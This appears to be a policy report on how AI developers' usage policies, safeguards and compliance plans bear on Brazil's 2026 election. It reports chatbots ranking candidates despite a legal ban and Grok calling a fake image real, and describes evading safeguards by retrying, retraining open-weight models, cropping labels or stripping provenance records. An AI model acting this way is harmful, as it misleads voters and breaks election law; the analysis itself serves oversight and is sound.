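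Anthropic's new list of electoral prohibitions no longer mentions voter targeting, which the company had singled out in August 2025. A campaign that divides its supporters by age and openly sends each group a different letter seems to comply, provided it respects privacy law. If the same campaign used OpenAI's tools, it would break OpenAI's rules both by segmenting the audience and by writing the letters.

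Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* prohibits impersonating a person, living or dead, without explicit disclosure, and making misleading claims about democratic processes, in both cases only if the user acts "in order to deceive". Google has no clause against campaigning itself. Swipe Insight's *Google Updates Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy with Clearer Guidelines* (2024) dates the text to a revision of 17 December 2024 and notes possible exceptions for educational, documentary and artistic work.

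The image-generation company Midjourney has the shortest and broadest rule. Its terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, bar users from putting its images in political campaigns or using them to sway a vote.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a candidate | Prohibits impersonation, fake endorsements and deceptive synthetic media | Prohibits it unless the maker discloses that the media is synthetic | Prohibits it if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Prohibits images that spread misinformation |
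| Honest campaign material | Prohibits "scaled" messaging; allows drafts for a person to deliver | Allows it | Allows it | Prohibits it |
| Targeted persuasion | Prohibits segmented messages and choosing who receives them | No specific electoral clause since November 2026 | No specific electoral clause | Covered by the general campaign ban |
| Voter suppression | Prohibits "demobilization" | Prohibits deception or intimidation that discourages voting | Prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes, if meant to deceive | Covered by the ban on influencing elections |

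All these rules have a practical weakness, because whether a clip breaks them often depends on what happens after the developer delivers it. Google's rule depends on the user's purpose, Anthropic's on whether a label stays attached, and OpenAI's on how widely the material will be shared. For example, the volunteer who uploads the rival's photograph can promise to label the clip and then crop the label out.

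### How developers enforce the policies, and what outsiders can check

A developer's first safeguard is training the model to decline certain requests. Anthropic tested this in April 2026 with 600 prompts about elections. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, or with about one mistake in 600.

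The models did less well in longer simulated conversations that copied, step by step, how someone might build an influence operation with fake personas and fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90 percent. If the failures were random, a persistent operator would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts with Opus and seven with Sonnet. A dozen similar attempts from one account might attract attention, which is a reason to have more than one safeguard.

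Refusals are the easiest part of enforcement for an electoral authority to check, because it can open an account, enter requests and record the responses without the developer's permission. It needs to repeat the test because the same prompt can produce different answers and developers replace their models several times a year.

Developers also run separate software, usually called classifiers, that checks prompts or outputs for signs of a violation. Anthropic uses such classifiers, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes a combination of automated systems and human review. A filter can also change an image instead of blocking the request. By 20 October 2026, five days before Brazil's runoff, OpenAI was turning images that depict election interference or might discourage voting into cartoons. Someone who asks for a photograph of burning ballot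 boxes should get an obvious drawing, which can still serve as social commentary but is harder to pass off as evidence.

Outsiders can see that a request failed or came back as a cartoon, but they usually can't tell which rule the filter applied. They also can't measure how often it blocks lawful satire across millions of conversations. Developers keep such details secret partly because forgers would use them. OpenAI redacted much of its description of how it handles complaints from the public version of its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), the compliance plan it filed with the TSE, though the court received the full text.

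After a user has received an output, the developer can still act against the account. Anthropic may warn customers or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI also restricts or closes accounts. Since 2025, OpenAI has relied on this part of enforcement most, but an electoral authority can verify very little of it because the company holds the logs. A judge who already has a suspicious video could demand the records of the account behind it, but those records would not show how many similar accounts the company had missed.

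Published threat reports give a partial view of that work. OpenAI publishes the results of its investigations into covert influence operations, and Anthropic has a team that investigates and disrupts coordinated abuse. An electoral authority can use a published case to look for the same operation on platforms, or to examine why it missed the operation. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and the total number of operations is unknown, so the reports don't show whether investigators found nearly all of them or very few.

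Anthropic's April tests give some indication of how well these measures work together. Researchers asked models to plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards and training in place, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task. When the researchers removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, the models Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each completed more than half the tasks, although Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. Most of the protection therefore came from the developer's choices about its own product, which it can reverse.

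### Requests that the law and the policies treat differently

Developers' policies differ on whether a candidate for state deputy in Brazil may use AI to make a campaign jingle that opens with the spoken notice required by Brazilian law. Anthropic and Google allow honest lyrics. OpenAI appears to let ChatGPT write lyrics for a human singer, by analogy with a speech, but a finished audio advertisement for mass distribution looks like the scaled campaign messaging it forbids. Midjourney's terms forbid using its service to make a matching campaign poster.

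The harm is limited because the candidate can switch suppliers. Still, a foreign company's terms may bar a small campaign from using a cheap tool that the court in its own country permits, and the campaign cannot appeal to an electoral judge.

Brazilian law could also prohibit a jingle with a convincing synthetic singer, because its deepfake ban extends to the voices of fictitious people. Before the 2026 amendments, Coura, Liz and Gomes warned in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the resolution treated similar content inconsistently. Generative AI could by then produce from scratch what had once required an existing video. The cautious choice is to have a person sing the AI-composed tune.

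Suppose a Brazilian campaign asks on Friday 2 October, two days before the vote, for a cartoon of its own candidate waving to voters, with a clear AI label. Posting it that day would break the blackout rule despite the label. Google's policy does not forbid the cartoon, because the label makes its origin plain. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to break any law that applies to them. That covers the cartoon, but the model can apply the rule only if it knows the country's electoral calendar. OpenAI's campaign rule probably forbids the cartoon too, but it would also have done so in July, before the blackout.

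An AI developer could not properly enforce the blackout rule even if its software tracked the election calendar, because the rule restricts posting and boosting synthetic content, but not making it. A campaign can generate a cartoon on Tuesday and either post it lawfully that evening or save it for Friday, and the developer receives the same request either way. Blocking every image of a candidate for four days would catch some violations, but it would also stop a teacher from making images for a class about the election. The platform records when content is posted, so it can better enforce a ban that depends on the date.

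The law and the policies also differ on parody. Suppose a comedian wants to make a realistic video of two presidential candidates singing a love duet, with the word "parody" on screen throughout. Anthropic expressly exempts clearly disclosed parody and satire from its rule on impersonation, and Google's requirement of deceptive intent has much the same effect. Under the definition the TSE adopted in September, however, the video would break the deepfake ban despite the caption if it served to help or harm a candidacy, because the figures look real.

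The comedian would probably escape the deepfake ban by using clumsy puppets instead of realistic figures, but would still need the label if the clip counted as propaganda. Since the policies mainly require disclosure and the ban covers realistic fakes, a developer could satisfy both by drawing candidates as labelled cartoons. OpenAI already does something similar for its narrow category of interference images. Using the technique for all political figures would allow more satire than a refusal and produce fewer convincing fakes.

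The two systems also differ on chatbots. A Brazilian campaign may use one to answer voters if it tells them they are talking to a machine, and Anthropic asks for the same disclosure. OpenAI forbids public-facing campaign chatbots altogether. But Brazil is stricter on voting advice. Paragraph 1-C of article 28 prohibits AI services from ranking candidates, even at a user's request, while the election clauses of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not forbid their own chatbots from doing so. Researchers have measured only this mismatch between the two systems.

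### What happened when researchers asked for voting advice

ITS Rio ran the first round of its study in March 2026, just before the TSE published the new rule, and the second in May, about two months after it took effect. The institute tested seven services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI, SpaceXAI's Grok, the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Perplexity, which answers questions by searching the web. Researchers opened a new free account on each and asked each question in a new conversation so earlier answers could not affect later ones.

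They asked who was running for president, whom they should vote for and who the best candidate was. They then asked for the best candidate for governor in each of five states, and the best presidential candidate on crime, health and the economy. They also asked a few questions about trust in the voting system. Because no court had yet interpreted the rule, the institute counted any ranking of candidates as a violation, whatever the criterion.

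ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026), the report on the second round, gives these shares of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates:

| Service | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Ranking became more common after the court banned it, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. The average for the other six services fell slightly, from 77 to 74 percent. In March Meta AI had systematically avoided political questions. In early April Meta replaced the Llama models behind it with a new series called Muse, and by May every answer contained a list, a table or a ranking, some with a section on what people were saying on social networks. ITS Rio considered the new model a possible cause. If so, a routine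 product update undid the most cautious behaviour in the sample despite the TSE's rule.

Most of the scores for individual services are percentages of the eleven questions about candidates, so one different answer moves a score by nine points. ChatGPT's score changed by a single answer. Claude's and DeepSeek's changed by about four answers each, which is more likely to reflect a real difference, though one run of each question can't rule out chance.

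The definition of ranking also matters. Asked in May who the best presidential candidate was, Claude declined to recommend anyone, then listed the main names with their poll results. ChatGPT similarly declined, then gave a list. A judge might well regard these answers as information rather than a ranking. Grok's answer on crime would be harder to defend, because it offered a "practical recommendation" that Ronaldo Caiado had the best proven record of reducing violence at state level. Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name for governor of São Paulo and cited betting odds from Polymarket, a foreign prediction market. Brazil's National Monetary Council had banned the sale of such election contracts the month before.

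When asked about the São Paulo race, DeepSeek refused to recommend anyone and sent the user to the electoral courts' websites and the candidates' programmes, which shows that it is technically possible for a service to answer this way. Across all seven services, the share of answers that mentioned official sources rose from 12 to 30 percent. Gemini's share rose from 8 to 58 percent, but it often added the advice to consult the TSE at the end of an answer that had already ranked the candidates.

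Factual errors appeared in 4 percent of answers in both rounds. The worst was a March answer from Perplexity that Brazil would not hold a presidential election in 2026. By May the errors were less serious, mostly politicians listed under parties they had left.

Journalists found the same behaviour between the two rounds. In April, AFP (2026) asked chatbots who the best candidates were, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all ranked them. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that the technically best options were Freitas, who had ruled out running for president, and Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais. Lula ranked between second and fifth, while Flávio Bolsonaro came last or did not appear. AFP didn't report how many times it asked, so its check shows that violations occurred but not how often.

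OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates and continues to refine its models. Google said that Gemini responds to users' prompts and that its answers do not necessarily reflect the company's views. Neither reply addresses the Brazilian rule, which applies even when a user prompts the answer. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could impose a daily fine, but that a company could challenge the amount.

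AFP also found that Grok told users a fake picture of Flávio Bolsonaro with a banker under investigation for fraud was real, and gave a date for the meeting. AFP's fact-checkers had established in March that the picture was fake. A ban on recommendations would not prevent this kind of error. Bolsonaro had urged his followers on X to "ask Chat what the truth is". A voter who doubts the hospital video may well ask a chatbot about it, and a confident wrong answer could persuade them that the fake is real.

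These results are compatible with Anthropic's near-perfect scores from the same spring. Anthropic measured whether Claude followed the company's own policy, which treats a balanced overview of the candidates as a good answer. ITS Rio measured the same kind of answer against Brazilian law and counted it as a violation. A company can therefore report that its model follows company rules very well while breaking a country's law, and an electoral authority that relies on developers' published scores will learn how well models follow company policy rather than the law.

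Archegas explained that developers cannot easily build a separate model for one election. That is true of retraining, but developers can also change the instructions a model receives. Anthropic already adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude's own website and app, and could presumably add a sentence about Brazilian law for users in Brazil. Developers adapted their products to the country in other ways. OpenAI arranged for live vote counts from The Associated Press in ChatGPT for Brazil as well as the United States, and Anthropic announced a banner that would direct Brazilians to reliable voting information. An instruction about Brazilian law would not work every time and would not reach applications that other companies build on the same models, but it might have prevented many of the plainest rankings.

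ITS Rio and AFP both tested written answers about candidates. Neither asked a generator to show a candidate saying something they never said, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on fakes like the hospital video. Researchers could easily adapt the method by asking each image, voice and video service for the same set of fakes, with and without the candidate's name, and counting how many it produced. They would need to use invented candidates or get the consent of the people depicted, to avoid creating the material they were studying.

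Such a test would need repeating during the campaign because the market for AI tools changes quickly. OpenAI closed the website and app for Sora, its video generator, on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the end of developers' access for 24 September, ten days before the first round. A study from early in the year would have assessed a tool that most Brazilians could no longer use by the campaign.

### Open-weight models

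All these policies depend on the developer running the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer or a rented server, the developer has no prompts to filter, no account to suspend, and no logs from which to write a threat report. The licence may still forbid deceptive use, but the developer will learn of a violation only if someone else finds the video and traces it.

Trained refusals protect less against misuse in a downloaded model than in a hosted service, because a person who controls the model's files can retry indefinitely without anyone noticing, or train the model further on examples in which it obeys. Once one person has retrained the model, others can download the altered version and use it with no more skill than the original required.

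ITS Rio found that the chatbot DeepSeek operates ranked candidates less often in May than in March. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of many of its models, and whatever caused the chatbot's improvement would not have changed a copy of a model downloaded in March. An electoral authority can persuade or order a company to change its service, but it has no comparable way to update files on thousands of private computers.

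Usage policies still have some value where open-weight models are available. Many people who make political fakes are in a hurry and will use whatever app is on their phone, so a refusal may stop them or leave them with a worse video. Some companies also run open-weight models as online services. These companies can filter requests and close accounts, and an authority can direct its demands to them instead of to the model's original developer.

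The organised campaign is the harder case because it can afford to hire someone to run a model privately and has the strongest motive to do so. A stricter policy at OpenAI or Google gives such a campaign another reason to switch to a private model, and if it does, the developer will have no logs of that work to provide as evidence. A court trying to establish who made the hospital video would then have to search the campaign's own computers.

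## How agreements and compliance plans tie company policies to electoral rules

The TSE is not a party to developers' usage policies, so it cannot make OpenAI enforce its ban on campaigning or stop Anthropic from dropping a clause. Brazil has tried two ways to give the court some influence over these policies. Since 2018 the TSE has made voluntary cooperation agreements with companies. In 2026 it also began to require compliance plans, in which large platforms and AI services explain how they will meet each electoral duty.

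### The voluntary agreements

On 16 July 2026 Nunes Marques met representatives of Meta, X, Telegram, LinkedIn, Google Brasil and the companies behind TikTok and the short-video app Kwai. Correio Braziliense reported that all seven signed memorandums with the court and joined its permanent programme against disinformation. OpenAI was not among them, as Neisser had predicted in March.

The TSE and the companies promised to work together in ways that vary with each company's service. The TSE's *Memorando de Entendimento* with Google lists the general aims as spreading official information, teaching people to judge what they read, and identifying and containing disinformation. X's memorandum also gives the court a channel for alerting X to suspect posts, including through SIADE, the TSE's alert system for electoral disinformation.

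The court's rules on compliance plans do not penalise a company for breaking a memorandum, but the alerts may still have legal force. Under article 9-D of the resolution, a platform that learns of a serious falsehood about the electoral process must act without waiting for a court order, and an alert from the TSE presumably counts as learning of it. Even a company that left the agreement would find it hard to deny knowing about a post the TSE had already flagged.

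This arrangement is a poor fit for AI developers. The TSE can send X a link to a post, but it has nothing to send OpenAI until ChatGPT has given a user a picture or an answer. To influence what happens before then, the court needs to know how the company's safeguards work.

### Who has to file a plan

The TSE made compliance plans compulsory in March 2026 by adding article 125-B to its resolution. For each duty, a company must state its measures, progress indicators, deadlines and expected results. The justices left the details to the court's president. Nunes Marques set them out in Ordinance 463, which he signed on 27 July and the TSE (2026) published on 30 July. Companies then had 17 days to write their plans, which were due on 16 August, the day the official campaign began.

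The duty covers platforms that carry other people's political content, messaging services with public channels or open groups, and services that let users generate synthetic content. A company must file a plan if it has more than five million monthly users in Brazil, counting every service in its corporate group. Google and Meta must therefore include Gemini and Meta AI in their plans, however few Brazilians use those chatbots. Anthropic and Midjourney have no large social network, so whether they must file depends on how many Brazilians use their own products. The court can demand a simplified plan from a smaller service that has a significant effect on the election.

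Email and closed video-meeting services, non-profit encyclopedias, and sites for developing and sharing open-source software are exempt from filing a compliance plan, but they must still obey the rest of the electoral rules. A site that distributes open-weight models could plausibly claim the open-source exemption. An organised campaign that downloads a model to avoid a developer's filters may therefore get it from a company that files no plan.

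The electoral courts' website hosts plans from OpenAI, Telegram and X Brasil, whose plan covers Grok. Telegram's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers only the app's public features, such as channels and open groups. An AI developer whose plan is not on the site has not necessarily broken the rule. It may fall below the threshold, or it may have published its plan elsewhere, since the ordinance makes each company responsible for publishing its own. When a plan is officially missing, the TSE posts a notice on its website naming the company as in default.

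### What an AI developer has to show

Nunes Marques tried to prevent companies from filing promotional material instead of concrete plans. Under the ordinance, a general commitment or statement of intent is not enough, and a company may not present its existing legal duty as the expected result. A company's own word does not prove compliance either. Companies can still choose their own technical methods, and the court sets no quotas for removing content.

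Article 15 of the ordinance deals specifically with generative AI. A developer must describe the safeguards that keep its system from breaking the bans in paragraph 1-C of the resolution's article 28, such as those on voting advice and sexual images of candidates. It must also explain how it detects attempts to get around these safeguards, how it labels synthetic content, and how often it tests its defences before and during the campaign. Neither article 15 nor paragraph 1-C mentions ordinary faked speech, so a developer reading the article in August had little reason to treat impersonation as a main concern.

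Article 22 requires a company to list the usage policies that govern political content on its service, show that they are compatible with electoral law, and identify any important changes it made to comply with the resolution. The company must also describe how it enforces the policies and how it avoids interfering with lawful content.

Article 19 is the most demanding of these provisions, though it concerns only paid promotion. It applies when a company's terms ban political advertising but a candidate buys an advertisement there anyway. If an electoral court finds that this happened, the company takes on the duties of a business that sells political advertising, including registration with the court, unless it can show, with documents in its compliance plan, that it had already taken steps to stop such purchases.

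This is a sensible way to treat a usage policy, because a ban that nobody enforces shouldn't protect the company that wrote it. But the court applied the principle only to advertising. If a developer's terms forbid impersonating candidates and its tool still produces the hospital video, the developer faces no comparable rule.

### What stays secret, and what happens to a company that files nothing

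Each plan has a public part and a restricted part. Companies may restrict test methods, detailed data and other information if publishing it would weaken a safeguard or reveal a trade secret. For every measure, however, they must publicly disclose what it does, which duty it serves and an aggregate indicator of its results. A description of the process does not count as an indicator.

Only TSE staff and collaborators whom the court formally designates may read the restricted layer. In exceptional cases, a company may withhold information even from them if it cites a trade secret, a foreign law that forbids disclosure, or a technical reason why the information can't be put into words. The court's president decides whether to accept the reason. If the president rejects it, the court records partial non-compliance and publicly identifies the item the company withheld.

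A company that misses the deadline gets a notice and five working days to file. As long as it has no plan, the court names the company on its website, bars it from the register of companies that may sell boosted electoral content, and places it under "direct regulatory supervision". This supervision means only that the court may ask for the information the plan should have contained, with at least ten working days for each answer. If the company doesn't answer, the court records another item of non-compliance and may ask again.

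The ordinance also contradicts itself about late plans. One paragraph ends the supervision when the court receives the plan, but the next continues it until the court has analyzed the plan.

An AI developer that sells no political promotion would face only some letters and some embarrassment. The ordinance allows lawsuits under article 96 of the Elections Law, but a party, coalition or candidate has to file them.

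### What OpenAI put in its plan and what it left out

OpenAI filed on the last permitted day. It built the plan around ChatGPT and sorted its services into six groups:

| Group | What it contains | How OpenAI treats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ChatGPT | Conversations, search, custom versions called GPTs, images and voice | Fully covered |
| 2. Third-party integrations | Apps and connectors that show outside content inside ChatGPT | Safeguards cover ChatGPT's own answers, not the outside content |
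| 3. Public sharing | Shared links, the GPT Store and ChatGPT Sites, a website builder | Covered for complaints, restrictions and risk assessment |
| 4. Image generation | Still images made in ChatGPT | Fully covered, with extra detail on labels and sexual content |
| 5. Advertising | Paid advertisements in ChatGPT | Political advertisements banned |
| 6. API and business uses | Other companies' products built on OpenAI's models, and business, educational and developer services | Outside the main scope |

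The last group, API customers, is the largest gap. An API, or application programming interface, lets another company send requests to OpenAI's models from its own product. OpenAI argues that it doesn't control what these customers build, so they must meet the ordinance's duties. That is reasonable for a company with tens of millions of users. But a small firm selling an AI video or leaflet tool to campaigns would fall below the five-million threshold and would not have to file a plan unless the court singled it out. OpenAI's plan doesn't cover the tool either, so the court would have no plan that does.

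OpenAI stresses that these customers remain subject to restrictions, and its usage policies apply to them. But the professionals who make campaign material probably use business accounts and specialised tools more than ordinary voters do. The plan gives the court the most detail about the product the public uses and the least about the products a campaign's suppliers are likely to buy.

OpenAI left its video generator, Sora, out of the plan's active features because it had closed the consumer app, but developers could still pay to use Sora for the first five weeks of the official campaign.

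OpenAI applies similar reasoning to third-party apps. If an app inside ChatGPT displays a ranking of candidates, OpenAI considers the ranking the app maker's responsibility. A voter who sees it in a ChatGPT window may not notice that it came from the app maker and not from OpenAI.

The ordinance sets out companies' duties in twelve articles. OpenAI considers six of them inapplicable to the services in its plan: those on proactive moderation, coordinated fake accounts, the blackout window, paid political content, the use of personal data for campaigning, and a company's own voluntary measures. The court allows such claims if the company justifies them, and several are convincing. ChatGPT has no public feed in which a post could go viral, and the blackout rule restricts publishing content rather than making it.

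The argument is weaker for ChatGPT Sites, which OpenAI launched as a test version in Brazil in July. A campaign supporter could use it to build and publish a website full of false claims. OpenAI compares its own role to that of a web host and makes the user responsible for moderation. But the ordinance expressly covers services that let people publish political content, and a website is published whether or not it appears in a feed.

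OpenAI also calls the article on coordinated fake accounts inapplicable, although its plan describes teams that investigate covert influence operations. The article would have required a way of notifying the TSE about such operations. The company must still report an extraordinary risk to the election within three days, but it has left itself to decide what counts as extraordinary.

### What OpenAI's evidence proves

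Under article 15, OpenAI describes the usual protections: trained refusals, automated filters and action against accounts. During the election, its staff also watch for wider patterns, such as a rise in attempts to impersonate candidates or fabricate evidence of electoral fraud.

The plan's main test of political neutrality uses about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, some emotionally charged. A language model scores ChatGPT's answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing political opinions of its own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. By this measure, two GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of a sample of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

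That last figure doesn't rule out bias in answers about voting, because most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 20,000 concerned whom to vote for, all of those answers could be biased and the overall rate would still be below 0.01 percent.

Like Anthropic's tests, this one doesn't measure whether a chatbot ranks candidates, which Brazil forbids. ChatGPT could rank candidates fairly and still score well on all five faults. It might even lose points for refusing to rank them, as Brazilian law requires, if the refusal were judged unjustified. This helps explain how OpenAI could report almost no bias in a chatbot that ranked candidates in most of its answers to ITS Rio.

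The results are also old, since they concern GPT-5, while the plan describes the safety work for a later model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. This shows considerable effort, but the public version does not include the number of successful attempts or any test involving Brazil's candidates.

OpenAI summarises its AI safeguards in a table with 35 rows. The column for monitoring and evidence of results is blacked out in every row, and two rows are blacked out completely. The company has a partial defence, because the ordinance keeps the detailed results of stress tests secret and lets companies supply some figures after the election. But the ordinance also requires a public indicator for every measure and forbids hiding a whole measure. On its face, the public version does not comply.

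OpenAI's answer on usage policies also gives little detail. It lists its terms and points to the clauses that support electoral integrity, such as those against campaigning, election interference and deception. When asked what it changed to comply with the resolution, it names no changes and says its existing documents already contain relevant restrictions. The current usage policies date from October 2025, and the cited version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, dates from December 2025. Both predate the TSE's March 2026 ban on voting recommendations by chatbots.

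The clauses OpenAI lists mostly restrict what users do, not how a chatbot answers a voter who asks which candidate is best on crime. The Model Spec addresses those answers more directly, since it instructs the model not to push political positions, but it could still allow an objective ranking of candidates.

In the plan, OpenAI makes one useful adjustment by permitting campaigns' internal work, such as drafting speeches, only if it does not involve conduct that Brazilian electoral law forbids. A campaign worker who reads only the company's help page might never learn of that condition.

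OpenAI admits that its measures "do not eliminate all possible risks", and correctly says that current AI models cannot guarantee error-free results. But the resolution bans every recommendation, and neither it nor the ordinance allows for an error rate. Under the ordinance, an approved plan also does not protect a company from liability. If ChatGPT recommends a candidate once in a thousand conversations, a judge must decide whether the company broke the rule or took reasonable care, and OpenAI's public plan offers no target that would help.

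A candidate who wants to complain about ChatGPT must use the same web form as everyone else. OpenAI gives her the treatment it reserves for parties only if it can verify her identity, for example through a party email address. Otherwise her complaint joins the general queue. The company says it lacks the data to verify candidates, since the TSE made their contact details confidential in 2026. The court could easily solve this by giving companies a way to confirm that a complainant is a candidate.

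### What X Brasil promised for X and Grok

X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers both the social network and the Grok chatbot. The local subsidiary that signed the plan maintains that it cannot control either service. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, would have to carry out the plan's promises about the chatbot.

On impersonation, X Brasil goes further than the ordinance requires. It cites the resolution's deepfake ban and says Grok's refusal systems reduce the risk of generating audio or video that would help or harm a candidate. OpenAI relies on broader rules against using a person's likeness without permission, which it backs with filters on its image generator. Neither company gives a figure for how often its tool refuses requests to impersonate a candidate.

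The two companies also interpret the blackout window differently. X Brasil promised to restrict media depicting candidates that Grok makes and publishes in Brazil throughout the window. This fits how Grok works on X, where it can create and publish an image in one step by replying publicly to a user. ChatGPT delivers images privately, and the user decides whether and when to post them.

X Brasil wrote that SpaceXAI "is implementing" safeguards on voting recommendations, but gave no completion date. The same part of the plan later describes measures as long established on X, so a reader cannot tell which of Grok's protections existed on the day the campaign opened. Grok had often ranked candidates in ITS Rio's May test, so the new safeguards needed to change its behavior substantially.

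X Brasil was more open about risk than OpenAI, which blacked out its whole risk table. X published scores for twelve risks, and synthetic media, including electoral deepfakes, shared the top scores for likelihood and severity with intimidation of voters and candidates. After accounting for its own controls, though, X rated all twelve as low or negligible. X made this assessment itself, and its conclusion that not even a medium risk remained during a bitter presidential election does not inspire much confidence.

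X bans political advertisements in Brazil and has made two specific promises about enforcing the ban. It expects no more than 50 advertisements to slip through during the election, and it aims to catch at least 80 percent of those before any user complains. These numbers may be too generous or too hopeful, but they can be checked, unlike a promise to "reduce the risk".

X's other promise was to keep candidates' official accounts out of the "For You" feed from 14 August until the runoff, unless a user already followed them. It published the filter's code under the name Brazil2026ElectionFilter. This does not prove that X runs the same code, but users can look for candidates in their feeds, and a researcher with a few dozen test accounts could find out fairly quickly whether the filter works. The filter would not have stopped the hospital video, however, because the volunteer posted it from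 an account with no visible tie to the campaign.

### After the plans arrived

A company that filed its plan on time received provisional permission to sell boosted electoral content before anyone at the court had judged the plan's quality. The court's president can later declare the plan fit or unfit, and if he declares it unfit, the company loses that permission. He can also ask questions, demand corrections or order a technical audit. The ordinance sets no deadline for his review.

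The timetable made a thorough review before the vote difficult. Seven weeks separated the filing deadline from the first round, and companies had at least ten working days to answer each request. The court could complete at most three rounds of questions, and only if it began immediately and followed up on each answer the same day.

Prosecutors opened an inquiry in September, during the campaign. The Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF) also hosts ITS Rio's chatbot study on its website. That study predates the plans, so it cannot show that companies broke the promises they made in August. Asking the chatbots the same questions again after 16 August would have tested those promises.

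The final reports are due on 19 December 2026, nine days after the scheduled certification of Lula and Alckmin. In them, companies must state whether they achieved each expected result, explain departures from the plan, and report technical failures and security incidents. X Brasil has promised to file a final report, and OpenAI lists its report as pending.

The reports should contain useful numbers for platforms, such as how much content platforms removed on their own initiative and how many networks of fake accounts they broke up. The reports may reveal much less about AI, because the ordinance lets developers omit the specific results of their stress tests. Also, a developer that promised in August only that its system would refuse forbidden requests can report in December that the system refused them.

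### Co-regulation or paperwork

Under this arrangement, which lawyers call co-regulation, a public authority sets the aims, companies choose the methods, and the authority checks the results. IDP discussed compliance plans as co-regulation in February 2026, the month before the TSE adopted them. Artigo 19 listed reservations about the new rules, but the plans were not among them. Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* reports on research that found social networks' election policies insufficient, though more developed than those of AI services. The study recommended permanent transparency and accountability mechanisms that include AI companies.

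The best argument for co-regulation is that judges should not design filters. A rule requiring OpenAI to use a particular classifier would be out of date within months and might block a great deal of lawful speech. A duty to explain lets engineers make the technical choices and still puts the company's position on record. Before August, a candidate harmed by an AI tool built on OpenAI's models could only guess whom OpenAI would consider responsible. Now her lawyers can quote OpenAI's answer, and the court can reject it before the next election.

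Plans also make companies easier to compare. X published its risk table, which suggests that OpenAI chose to redact its own rather than having to for technical reasons. If the court keeps the same format for the 2028 municipal elections, researchers will be able to see which promises companies kept, changed or dropped.

But the TSE depends on the companies for nearly everything it knows about their compliance. The companies choose the tests, run them and decide what to count. The court can order an audit, but auditing a chatbot used by millions of people takes specialists, computing resources and access to systems that OpenAI runs from the United States. Outside experts on the court's monitoring committee are not allowed to see restricted information. The court could probably solve this by formally appointing a few of them as collaborators, or by using its power to make agreements with universities.

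Developers also replace their models often, and a replacement can behave quite differently, as Meta AI's apparently did. The ordinance requires an updated plan within 48 hours of a substantial change in risk or features, but exempts routine changes. A company could easily regard a new model as routine, and the court could not tell whether that was correct unless someone tested the model.

On the evidence so far, the critics have the better case about AI developers. The plan OpenAI gave the court includes a good deal about how the company sees its responsibilities, but the public version includes almost nothing about whether ChatGPT complied with the ban on recommendations. The restricted version may contain better evidence, but voters, rival candidates and journalists cannot use it. The sanctions for a weak plan also have little effect on a company that sells no political advertising.

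The court could fix much of this without a new law, because Article 10 of the ordinance already allows the court's president to demand additional indicators. He could give every large chatbot company the same set of questions in Portuguese, require each company to put them to its chatbot every week during the campaign, and publish the share of answers that rank or recommend a candidate. Court staff could ask a sample of the same questions from ordinary accounts to catch false reporting. The cost would be small, since ITS Rio did something similar with seven free accounts. Adding fake-speech requests for image and voice tools would let the court measure the kind of harm that its rules for AI services leave out.

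## Labels and origin data from generator to voter

A developer that allows a request can still mark the result as AI-made. If the mark survives and a platform detects it, voters may see a label even when the person who posted the content disclosed nothing. Brazil needs such marks because a campaign that wants to deceive people won't add the label that article 9-B requires.

### How companies mark AI content

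The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. When a tool that supports C2PA makes an image, it adds a record to the file that identifies the tool and describes how the image was made. The tool also puts a digital fingerprint of the image in the record and signs the whole record with a secret key, so that anyone with the right software can verify it. This check fails if somebody alters the image but leaves the old record in place, and it can't be done at all if somebody deletes the record.

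A valid record shows where a file came from. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes this from whether the file's content is true. For example, a genuine photograph of a hospital that closed for repairs years ago could have valid credentials and a caption that blames the wrong candidate for the closure.

The bigger weakness is that forgers can delete a file's record. To discourage this, people would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, but *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that real files would then need records too. This would be a serious drawback during a campaign, because it would cast doubt on voters' phone videos of rallies if they had no records.

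An invisible watermark is harder to lose than metadata because it is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID makes slight changes that people don't notice but a matching detector can find, and these can survive a screenshot or a re-saved copy. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that SynthID's image version is more than 99 percent robust against common edits, but warns that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who knows its inner workings.

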